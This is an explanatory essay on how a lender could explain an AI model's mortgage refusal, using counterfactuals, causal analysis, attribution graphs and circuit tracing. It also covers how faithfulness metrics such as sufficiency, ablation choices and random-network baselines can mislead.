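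A language model is unlikely to apply two separate tests, but it can produce a similar problem. The mortgage model's margin is -1.2. Suppose that raising the score to 660 would add 0.7 and lowering the ratio to 90% would add 0.9. Neither change alone reverses the refusal, but if the effects add up, making both brings the margin to +0.4 and the model approves. Here the lender can at least compare the sizes of the two effects, although they depend on the values it chose. A ratio of 85%, for example, might have been enough by itself.

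### The case for leaving the box closed

So far the lender has needed only inputs and outputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that the person affected usually needs nothing more. In their view, an explanation should help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time, and none of these requires knowing the algorithm's internal logic. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. They doubt that anyone could explain the workings of a network with millions of parameters to a layperson, and they point out that an input counterfactual reveals much less of the lender's trade secrets than such an explanation would.

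They also explain how to compute one. The software searches for a hypothetical applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x but receives the desired result y′, by minimizing

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, d measures the distance between the two applicants, and the search increases λ until the result is close enough to y′. Minimizing the distance keeps the hypothetical applicant similar to the real one.

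Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict students' first-year law school grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. For one student with an average of 3.7, an LSAT score of 48 and an above-average prediction, they asked what changes would have brought the prediction down to the mean. With ordinary squared distance, the search changed the grade average to -1.6, which is impossible, and barely changed the LSAT score. When they scaled each variable by how much it typically varies and added up the absolute differences, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the LSAT score fell to 32.4. A lender's choice of distance could likewise determine whether its letter to an applicant is about income or the deposit, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals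 rather than only the nearest.

Part of their legal argument, that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, is out of date because it predates the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. But the form of explanation the Court suggested there is very close to theirs, which strengthens the practical side of their case.

### What the inputs leave out

One objection is that counterfactuals show what mattered but not how, which can affect what a truthful notice contains. For example, two programs could implement the lender's rule in different ways. Program A runs both tests on every application and refuses if either fails. Program B checks the credit score first and, if it is too low, refuses without reading the ratio. Both programs give the same answer to every possible application, so testing inputs against outputs cannot distinguish them.

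They nevertheless differ in what caused this refusal. Halpern analyses a forest fire with the same structure as Program B, in which a dropped match can start the fire only if lightning has not already done so. When both occur, lightning is the sole cause under every version of the definition, and the match is not even part of a cause. If the lender uses Program B, the ratio was never "actually considered", and the accurate American notice gives only the credit score. That notice would be less helpful than one listing both problems, since the applicant may repair the score and then be refused because of the ratio. Barocas and colleagues help to explain this conflict by treating the American principal reasons as a justification of the decision and counterfactuals as guidance for next time. The official methods for selecting principal reasons do not involve checking what would have changed the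 result.

Anyone can check whether an ordinary program considered the ratio by reading its code, but a neural network has no such code to read, so an analyst would have to intervene on its activations. A transformer also runs every layer on every application and has no exact equivalent of stopping early, though later layers may not use what earlier ones computed about the ratio. It isn't clear when a network that processes the ratio this way has "considered" it, and Regulation B's commentary does not define the word.

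Another objection is that an input counterfactual may not generalize. The letter about 85% is true of one file, and only while the lender keeps the same model. Barocas and colleagues list stability over time among the assumptions that make such explanations useful, along with *monotonicity*, which means that moving further in the recommended direction never makes things worse. A network might violate monotonicity by approving at 85% and refusing at 80%. Effects along different routes inside the network can also cancel out. Suppose a lower income reduces the margin by 0.4 along one route and raises it by 0.4 along another. Editing the income on this form then changes nothing, but on a form where only one of the routes is active, it could decide the outcome. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, income has no total effect here, although it contributes along each route. Detecting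 those contributions requires intervening on the routes themselves.

A tradition in the philosophy of science supports looking inside the model. The "new mechanists" explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts that produce it, what each part does and how they are organized, an approach that two of them summed up as "explaining why by explaining how". Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies it to neural networks. The analyst breaks the network's behaviour into smaller operations (decomposition), finds the components that perform them (localization) and can then combine these in a model of the whole (recomposition). Rabiza argues that this can uncover elements that traditional explanation methods overlook. However, his case studies come from image recognition and language modelling, and none involves a decision that had to be explained to the person it affected.

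The best reply, also from this tradition, is Rabiza's point that how far down an explanation should go depends on practical considerations and the interests of the people who need it. An applicant can reasonably stop at the credit score. An American notice may stop there too, and a European controller may be able to stop at an input counterfactual. For these recipients the law mostly requires difference-makers, which the lender can usually find without examining the network's internals. Mechanism matters more to a validator who must judge how the model will treat applications nobody has tested, or to a court that needs to know which of two equally plausible procedures the lender "actually applied".

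### Discrimination and proxies

Discrimination law also often uses a but-for test, such as whether the lender would have approved the same application from someone of another race. If the form records race, the lender can edit that field and rerun the model. Wachter and colleagues used their law-school network to look for changes that would bring Black students with below-average predictions up to the average. One change they found was to switch the students' race to white, which showed that race had affected those predictions. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

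Proxies are harder to test. If the form omits race but includes a postcode, the model may infer race from the postcode, and there is no race field to edit. Changing the postcode also changes the property's location, which legitimately affects its value as security. An experiment inside the network might separate the postcode's use as a proxy for race from its use in valuing the property, by showing that the model computes something that tracks race and that removing it changes the answer. The analyst would still have to show that this feature does not simply track house prices.

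Some discrimination claims require neither a counterfactual nor a mechanism. Under the theory of *disparate impact*, a lender can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The evidence for the harm is a comparison of outcomes across many applicants. Wachter and colleagues themselves think that large-scale statistics are likely to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

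American credit law now provides less support for this theory. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a rule in force since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test" from Regulation B and states that the ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. A former senior CFPB official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* called the rule an invitation to discriminate and thought courts might well reject it. The change affects mortgages less than credit cards or personal loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that disparate-impact claims against many residential lenders remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, and that the rule does not alter state law. Our lender would therefore still have to compare approval rates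 between groups, even if it could trace every refusal through the network.

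## How is a causal account of one decision built from features and circuits?

The lender's analyst can begin without identifying any features. She first looks for the places in the network where the processing of the refused application starts to differ from that of one the model would approve. She then examines how those places connect, and finally tries to determine what they represent.

### Comparing the refusal with an approval

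She needs an approved application that matches the refused one as closely as possible, so she changes the credit score from 640 to 720 and nothing else. If both scores take the same number of tokens, the two texts line up position by position. The model denies the original with a margin of -1.2 and approves the edited version with a margin of +2.0. She stores the activations from the approved run, then runs the refused application again with a single activation (say, the one at the last position after layer 18) replaced by its counterpart from the approved run. This replacement raises the refused application's margin from -1.2 to +0.9.

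Researchers usually report such a result as a share of the gap between the two runs:

score = (patched margin − denied margin) / (approved margin − denied margin)

For this patch, the score is (0.9 + 1.2) / (2.0 + 1.2) = 2.1 / 3.2, or about 0.66. A score of 0 means the patch left the margin unchanged, and a score of 1 means it reproduced the approved run's margin. Scores can fall outside that range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for a nearly identical formula. For example, a patched margin of -1.5 would give a score of about -0.09, meaning the patch moved the margin slightly further toward refusal.

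The 0.66 suggests that by layer 18, about two thirds of the credit score's effect on the answer had reached the last position. The rest probably arrives later, when attention copies it from the position of the 640, which the analyst left unchanged. She can trace how the information moved by repeating the experiment at every layer and position.

The score depends on the scale she uses. Measured in probabilities, the patch raises approval from 23% to 71%, against 88% in the approved run, for a score of 0.74. If she recorded only the decision, the patch would score 1 for turning "deny" into "approve", while a patch that raised the margin to -0.1 would score 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including at least one measure that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits, because most patching effects add up on that scale, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects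 near a threshold. The choice of scale can also change where an effect seems to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced factual recall in the language model GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of the subject's name looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

The analyst should also run the experiment in reverse, by putting an activation from the refused application into the approved one. Patching the refused run shows whether the original activation was necessary for the refusal, while patching the approved run shows whether that activation is enough to cause one. As with the overdetermined applicant, a refusal can have more than one sufficient cause inside the network. Suppose two attention heads each carry the low score to the last position, and either is enough to make the model refuse. If the analyst replaces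 one head's output in the refused run, the model still refuses because the other head still carries the score, and she might conclude that neither head matters. But inserting either output into the approved run produces a refusal.

The comparison application can also mislead her. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that some ways of altering a prompt push the network into unusual internal states, which can produce large scores that mean little. A credit score of 720 is normal on a mortgage form, but a blank or a row of zeros is unusual, so a patch from a form with either one might show only how the model handles invalid entries.

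### Searching for the whole circuit

Patching one activation at a time is slow. A form of 400 tokens in a 32-layer model has 12,800 combinations of layer and position, and each requires a separate run. The analyst also needs the connections between components to build a circuit, and there are even more of those. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) credits Conmy and colleagues with automating the search through repeated patching, but the automated search still had to run the model at every step.

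*Attribution patching* replaces most of those runs with an estimate. In the form *Conversations* (2025) gives, applied to the mortgage case, it is

estimated effect = (approved activation − denied activation) × gradient

where the gradient measures how fast the margin changes as one nudges the activation in the refused run. The computer can calculate the gradients for every activation in a single backward pass through the network, so the analyst needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass instead of 12,800 experiments. The estimate assumes that the margin keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one activation to the other. For the patch at layer 18 it might come out at 1.6, when the true effect was 2.1.

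*Edge attribution* applies the same idea to connections. In outline:

1. For each connection, the software takes the difference between what the sending component outputs in the two runs and multiplies it by the margin's sensitivity at the receiving component.
2. It ranks the connections by the size of the result and keeps the highest.
3. The analyst runs the model with only those connections carrying their original values, and checks whether it still refuses by about the same margin.

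She should also check that every part of the circuit is needed. Lan and colleagues call this minimality, meaning that removing any one component should make the circuit match the full model less well. Without this condition, she could include almost the entire network in her explanation of the refusal.

Even a circuit that passes both tests may consist of attention heads and MLPs that each do several unrelated jobs. Ameisen and colleagues note that many automated methods isolate the important components but don't interpret them. The lender might learn that head 7 in layer 12 matters but still be unable to explain what it does.

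### A readable stand-in for the model

Ameisen and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, addressed this problem by building a second version of the model out of features. A sparse autoencoder cannot do this on its own, because it describes the contents of an activation and not the calculation that produced it. They used *transcoders* instead, which take the input to an MLP and learn to predict its output by way of a small number of active features. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

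predicted MLP output at layer 5 = sum of the contributions of active features from layers 1 to 5

Training penalizes both prediction errors and heavy use of features. The largest set of transcoders the researchers trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. An average of 235 were active on each token.

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*. The copy is imperfect. For a small research model, the best one matched the original's next token on half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt by adding back, at every layer and position, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also freeze the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and its normalization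 scaling factors.

The corrected version reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly because the corrections make up for any difference between the two outputs. The match therefore does not guarantee that the model reached its answer by the same steps.

Freezing makes one feature's direct effect on another equal to the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and these effects add up. An *attribution graph* displays them for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call *error nodes*. Error nodes influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph leads into them, so the analyst can see how much they contributed but cannot trace where that contribution came from.

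A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so software prunes it. The software ranks each node by its direct and indirect influence on the output and, by default, keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. For one acronym-completion prompt, the default left 55 nodes and a looser setting left 236. The choice of threshold could determine whether a factor appears in the lender's explanation. A feature that tracked the applicant's ethnicity might be pruned because its influence is small, even though a court would want to know about it.

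The analyst then names the remaining features and groups those with similar roles into what Ameisen and colleagues call *supernodes*. They grouped the features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

### A graph for the mortgage refusal

The table below lists each group's contribution to the margin in a possible graph for our applicant. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the groups act on the output directly and do not influence one another.

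| Source | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| Low credit score features | -1.5 |
| High loan-to-value features | -0.9 |
| Stable income features | +0.8 |
| Other features | +0.7 |
| Error nodes | -0.3 |
| **Total** | **-1.2** |

The credit score features contribute most to the refusal. The graph predicts that removing them would give a margin of -1.2 + 1.5 = +0.3, which is an approval. This prediction alone is not enough to justify writing to the applicant.

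The last contribution, from the error nodes, makes this prediction uncertain. The predicted margin is only 0.3 above zero, which is no more than the amount the graph leaves unexplained. The prediction depends on the error nodes staying at -0.3 when the credit score features are removed, but nobody knows what those nodes represent. If removing the features also changed the unexplained part to -0.7, the margin would be -0.1 and the model would still refuse. If the unexplained part were itself a response to the low credit score that the transcoders failed to capture, it might vanish too, and the margin would be +0.6. The loan-to-value ratio has the same uncertainty, because the predicted margin without its features is -0.3, a refusal by no more than the unexplained amount.

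The analyst can therefore say that, in the corrected replacement model, the features she interprets as low credit score contributed most to the refusal. She can also treat "without them, the model would have approved" as a hypothesis worth testing. She cannot yet tell a regulator that these features caused the real model to refuse, and the graph alone would be weak support for a letter.

The graph also does not show how much a better score would have helped the applicant. The lender already knows this from the comparison run, in which a score of 720 raised the margin by 3.2. That is more than twice the effect of removing the low-score features, probably because a good score also activates features that favour approval. Those features are missing from the graph of the refusal, which shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, and it seems serious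 for refusals, which often depend on something the application lacked. They suggest comparing pairs of prompts to find the missing features, so the analyst should also make a graph of the approved application.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also can show that information about the 640 reached the last position, but not why the model moved it there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active just after option B, but it didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Our lender's prompt also asks the model to choose between listed answers. If the model compares the applicant with the lender's standards mainly in its attention patterns, the graph could miss that comparison too.

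### Testing the graph on the real model

An experiment on the original network can address most of these doubts. The analyst runs the refused application through the real model, subtracts the contributions of the low credit score features from its activations, and measures the new margin. A result near +0.3 supports the graph. A result of -0.1 would mean the refusal did not depend on those features alone, though they still accounted for 1.1 of the margin and would probably belong among the principal reasons.

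How the analyst sets up the experiment affects how much it can prove. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during their own interventions and hold MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer. They acknowledge that this setup is nearly certain to confirm the direct effects in a graph, because it repeats the calculation that produced them. The stronger test is whether the predicted knock-on effects appear later in the network. Our simplified graph contains only direct effects, so the analyst should let the attention patterns and every later layer respond freely, as they did when the model produced the applicant's refusal.

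Ameisen and colleagues often had to do more than switch features off to change an output. They typically set each feature to the negative of its original value, or to a larger negative multiple. In the mortgage graph, reversing the credit score features would turn -1.5 into +1.5 and predict a margin of +1.8, which leaves plenty of room for error. But as with steering, an approval after this reversal shows only that the features can affect the decision. To show that the model would have approved *but for* these features, the analyst has to remove them without reversing their effect.

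Swapping features is a more specific test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Simply disrupting the model's reasoning would hardly have produced California's capital. The analyst could likewise replace the low-score features with those from the approved application and check whether the margin moves towards +2.0.

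### A medical diagnosis

The published example closest to a regulated decision is also in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a clinician should ask about. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

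The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the graph contained a group of features that are normally active in text about it. Features for the patient's condition and symptoms fed into this group, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure second. The preeclampsia group then activated features for further symptoms of the disease, including the two likely answers. An alternative, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, was also active but weaker.

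Lindsey and colleagues tested the middle of this chain by suppressing the preeclampsia features in the real model. Activity in the features for other preeclampsia symptoms dropped sharply, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is good evidence that the original answer depended on an internal representation of preeclampsia. The new answer also fits the diagnosis that the graph had shown as the runner-up.

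The experiment does not separately test how much each symptom contributed. The ranking of pregnancy above blood pressure comes from the graph, and a doctor who wanted to "independently review the basis" of the recommendation might care more about that ranking than about the intermediate features. The simple method would help here, since anyone can change the blood pressure in the prompt and rerun the model.

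Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case and warn that it does not show interpretability tools are ready to replace expert review. In another, less clear case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Heart failure features received input from the symptoms. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also supported the answer but received only weak input from anything the patient had reported. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses, and the graph would show a clinician only part of the basis for the answer.

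### Newer versions and the cost of an explanation

The tools are now fairly easy to obtain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for models whose weights anyone can download, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations. The library needs a model's weights and activations, so a lender cannot use it on a model available to them only through a vendor's online service.

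Much of the work in 2026 applies the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it on a version of Google's Gemma that accepts images and text, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to image generators, where interventions guided by the graph did less damage than a simpler alternative but still destroyed a third of the objects in one model's pictures. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) may be more useful to lenders. It traces the inputs to a probe for a chosen concept instead of to the model's output, so an analyst whose probe detected ethnicity in the activations could ask which parts of the application that information came from.

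Nobody appears to have published the cost of explaining one decision this way, but its main components are known. Training the transcoders is a one-off expense. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a set would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. The lender might also need to add its own kind of text to the training data. Lindsey and colleagues found very few features for refusing harmful requests in transcoders trained only on general text, and a general-purpose set may also have few features for refusing mortgages.

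Computing the graph takes more computation for longer documents, in proportion to the number of active features. At 235 features per token, a 400-token form would have about 94,000. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. A real mortgage file, with bank statements and a valuation report, would contain many thousands of tokens.

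The analyst's time is probably the largest recurring cost. According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, a trained person usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. But they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failures take as long as successes, each usable explanation takes four to eight hours of skilled work before any validation, and three out of four refused applicants would get no explanation.

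Automation could shorten this process. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features, one of the most laborious steps. The test covered only 15 reference graphs from a single model. The grouping method also ignores where in the prompt each feature is active, so on a mortgage form it could mix up the applicant's figures with those of a co-borrower further down the page.

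## Does the account match what the model computes?

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches the computation that produced the output. The analyst's account of the mortgage refusal could be clear, seem right to an underwriter and still be unfaithful. She has no record of the true reasons for the refusal to check it against, so she has to use the account to predict the results of experiments on the network, then run those experiments. Researchers turn the results into scores, which depend on how they run the experiments.

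### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Suppose the analyst has a circuit that she thinks produced the refusal. She can ablate everything outside it and see whether what is left still refuses. This measures *sufficiency*, and many papers simply call the result "faithfulness". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this version in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods:

sufficiency = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

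Each term is a margin. The full model's margin is -1.2. Suppose replacing every component's output with its average over the lender's past applications gives a margin of +0.8, and the circuit alone gives -0.9. The score is then (-0.9 − 0.8) / (-1.2 − 0.8) = 0.85.

*Comprehensiveness* comes from the opposite experiment, in which the analyst ablates only the circuit and lets everything else run:

comprehensiveness = (full model − model without the circuit) / (full model − everything ablated)

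If the margin rises to +0.3, the score is (-1.2 − 0.3) / (-1.2 − 0.8) = 0.75. The model now approves, but a quarter of the effect remains. Either components outside the circuit were also pushing towards refusal, or they started doing so once the circuit was removed.

The whole network scores 1 on both measures, so the analyst also has to check that every component is needed (minimality). Removing components one at a time is a poor test, because a component with a duplicate will look unnecessary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts a component as necessary if removing it matters once some set of the others is already gone.

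Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in which some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. On average, the full model's logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. The circuit alone fell 0.46 short of that, achieving 87% of the model's performance.

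They also tested *completeness*, meaning that the circuit and the full model should still agree after the same components are removed from both. (Comprehensiveness roughly corresponds to removing the whole circuit.) The two stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups with the same role. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the effect they were trying to explain. A circuit with fewer heads fell only 0.1 short of the full model, yet its incompleteness was easier to show. A high sufficiency score is therefore weak evidence that the analyst has found everything that mattered.

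### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages rather than zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an earlier one's usual output. They averaged over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences share, such as their grammar. The 87% therefore describes how the model selects between two names, not how it predicts that a name should come next.

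Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They list six choices an experimenter must make, including whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, what to put in place of the removed activations, and whether to ablate at every position in the text. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same choices.

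Ablating connections instead of components raised the circuit's score substantially. Using activations from individual sentences instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis, with connections ablated at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Averaging the logit differences before taking the percentage gave lower scores than averaging the percentages for each sentence.

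Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit performs. They show this with tiny transformers compiled from a written program, so the correct circuit is known. In one of them, one connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, while replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under the first method but not the second. Three search algorithms recovered the correct circuit perfectly once it was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. Before that, they had seemed to miss part of it.

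The lender's account of "the circuit behind the refusal" is therefore incomplete without a reference group. If the analyst averages over all past applications, the circuit explains why the model treated this applicant differently from a typical one. If she instead averages over applications that all had a loan-to-value ratio of about 92%, the explanation will largely exclude that ratio. Regulation B's commentary similarly lets creditors compare an applicant with those who narrowly passed or with all applicants. Either reference group could be reasonable here too, provided the analyst says which she used.

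The scores also vary from one input to the next, which is a more serious problem for individual decisions. The middle half of Miller and colleagues' scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The formula divides by the full model's margin, so the percentages become unstable when that margin is near zero. Borderline applicants have margins near zero, and a small error in the explanation is most likely to matter for them. An average of 87% over thousands of applications would be weak evidence that the circuit accounts for any particular one.

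### How closely the copies match

Attribution graphs describe a replacement model, which adds another gap between the account and the original model. Ameisen and colleagues' best uncorrected replacement matched the original's next token only half the time, and the corrected version is built to match. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can publish only those cases, but a lender owes an explanation to every applicant it refuses.

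The unexplained share of a graph depends on the total it is measured against. In the mortgage graph, the error nodes contributed -0.3. The contributions add up to 4.2 if their signs are ignored, so the error nodes account for about 7% of the total influence. But they account for a quarter of the -1.2 that the lender has to explain. Reporting only the 7% would make the graph look more complete than it is for the lender's purpose.

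Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features can match the full model much less closely than Wang and colleagues' circuit did. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports sufficiency scores for two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence, where a score of 1 means the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's. In Google's Gemma the circuits scored 0.07 and 0.23, so they reproduced little of the model's preference. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, one circuit scored 3.48, presumably because it left out features that normally weaken the preference. Lowering the threshold for including features moved the scores slowly towards 1 but made the circuits larger and harder to read.

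### A common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB so that researchers could compare methods on the same tasks and models, with a private test set that no one can tune a method on. One half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. For each method, it takes circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and computes

circuit–model distance = average over circuit sizes of |1 − sufficiency|

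A distance of 0 means the circuits behave exactly like the full model. Randomly chosen circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method for each model scored 0.03 or less on the indirect-object task and simple arithmetic, and between 0.05 and 0.09 on multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the best distance was 0.18. These results are much better than those of random circuits, but they get worse as the tasks become more realistic. A mortgage file is longer and more varied than any of these tasks.

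The formula also makes the methods look somewhat better than they are. It gives equal weight to every circuit size, from no connections to the whole network, so half the weight falls on circuits with more than half of the model's connections. Circuits that large would hardly count as explanations of a refusal.

MIB includes one model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one about 81% of the time. Patching each connection individually, which is slow but measures its effect exactly, did worse than random ranking. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for this method, which may explain part of the result. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection imperfectly predicts the effect of removing many together.

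The other half of MIB tests whether an analyst has located a particular quantity in the network. For example, someone might propose that a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and point to the activations that hold the carry. The experimenter replaces those activations with the ones from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the proposal is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. In Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, the best result for the carry was 65%, from a method that trains directly on the hypothesis. Ordinary neurons reached 58% and sparse autoencoder features 55%. Across the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found these features no better than neurons, although they were meant to be an improvement.

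A public competition later in 2025 improved several of these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that it helped to combine several circuit-finding methods and to discard connections whose effect changed sign from sample to sample. There was no clear winner. One entry beat the best earlier distance or came within 0.03 of it in eight of the nine combinations of model and task it attempted. In the ninth, the colour questions in Llama, it scored 0.45, which was worse than the best earlier score of 0.09. For locating the country of a city in Llama, a new method raised the best accuracy from 64% to 79%. However, Arad and colleagues caution that the most flexible methods of this kind may be able to find a quantity that the model does not contain, because the search tool has learned the answer itself.

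In this half of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues use only examples that the model answers correctly, so the scores don't measure how well the methods work when the model is wrong. A refused applicant is most likely to demand an explanation when the model may have made a mistake.

### When the intervention itself misleads

All these scores assume that changing an activation shows what it was doing. This assumption can fail when the change pushes the network outside its normal range, as replacing activations with zeros or random noise often does. Copying activations from another application is safer, because each component then holds a value that it takes for some applicant. But the combination of original and copied values may still be abnormal. For example, if half of the network is processing a credit score of 640 and the other half 720, the experiment shows how the model handles contradictory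 information about an applicant.

Another problem is that other components can compensate for the ones removed. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. They had expected the circuit to fail. They speculate that the cause is dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work that calls this the "hydra effect".

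If the analyst removes the mortgage model's low-score features and it still refuses, those features may still have produced the original refusal, because other parts of the network can compensate for their removal. Similarly, lightning can start a forest fire that a dropped match would otherwise have started. To test whether the features produced the refusal, she can repeat the removal with the possible backups frozen at their values from the original run, as Halpern's modified definition allows. She should not report this result as showing whether the model would have approved without the features, or the reverse, since that question requires letting the rest of the network respond.

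The subtlest problem arises when an analyst patches a single direction instead of a whole activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output by activating a *dormant pathway* that played no part in the original computation.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first records whether the credit score is good, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, and the model would approve if it were 1, but it is 0 for every real application. The refused application is at (-1, 0) and the approved one is at (1, 0). The analyst, who knows none of this, patches the diagonal direction that increases both numbers equally. The two applications differ along this direction, so the patch moves the refused one to (0, 1), and the model approves it. She would probably conclude that she had found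 where the model uses the credit score, even though neither number contributed to the refusal.

She could discover the mistake here by patching the whole activation. That moves the refused application to (1, 0), where the second number is still 0, and the decision doesn't change. She should be suspicious when patching part of an activation has a much larger effect than patching all of it. Makelov and colleagues argue that showing a patched direction is faithful takes additional evidence, though they don't think the illusion rules out patching directions. The features in an attribution graph are also directions, so swapping them between applications probably carries some of the same risk.

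### Explanations of random networks

An analyst can also check whether her method produces an explanation when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The equivalent test in AI is to run the usual analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

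According to the paper, earlier studies had already obtained plausible results from random networks with probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm. Its own experiments concern probes. The remedy it proposes is to run the same method on B randomized copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

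A small p means random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

The paper applied the test to BERT, an older language model from Google, using probes that judged whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the network. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers passed the test. The paper explains that much of this information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers. The mortgage model's activations might likewise reveal the applicant's income bracket because the income is written on the form.

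Randomizing every weight is a weak test of a claim about lending. The paper also suggests milder comparisons, such as randomizing a few layers or using a partly trained version of the model. The lender could compare against its own model from before it was trained on loan decisions. If the analysis finds the same "thin borrower equity" circuit in that earlier version, the circuit may reflect how language models read any form with numbers in it. Lan and colleagues likewise recommend that auditors check whether a method's results get worse on randomized models.

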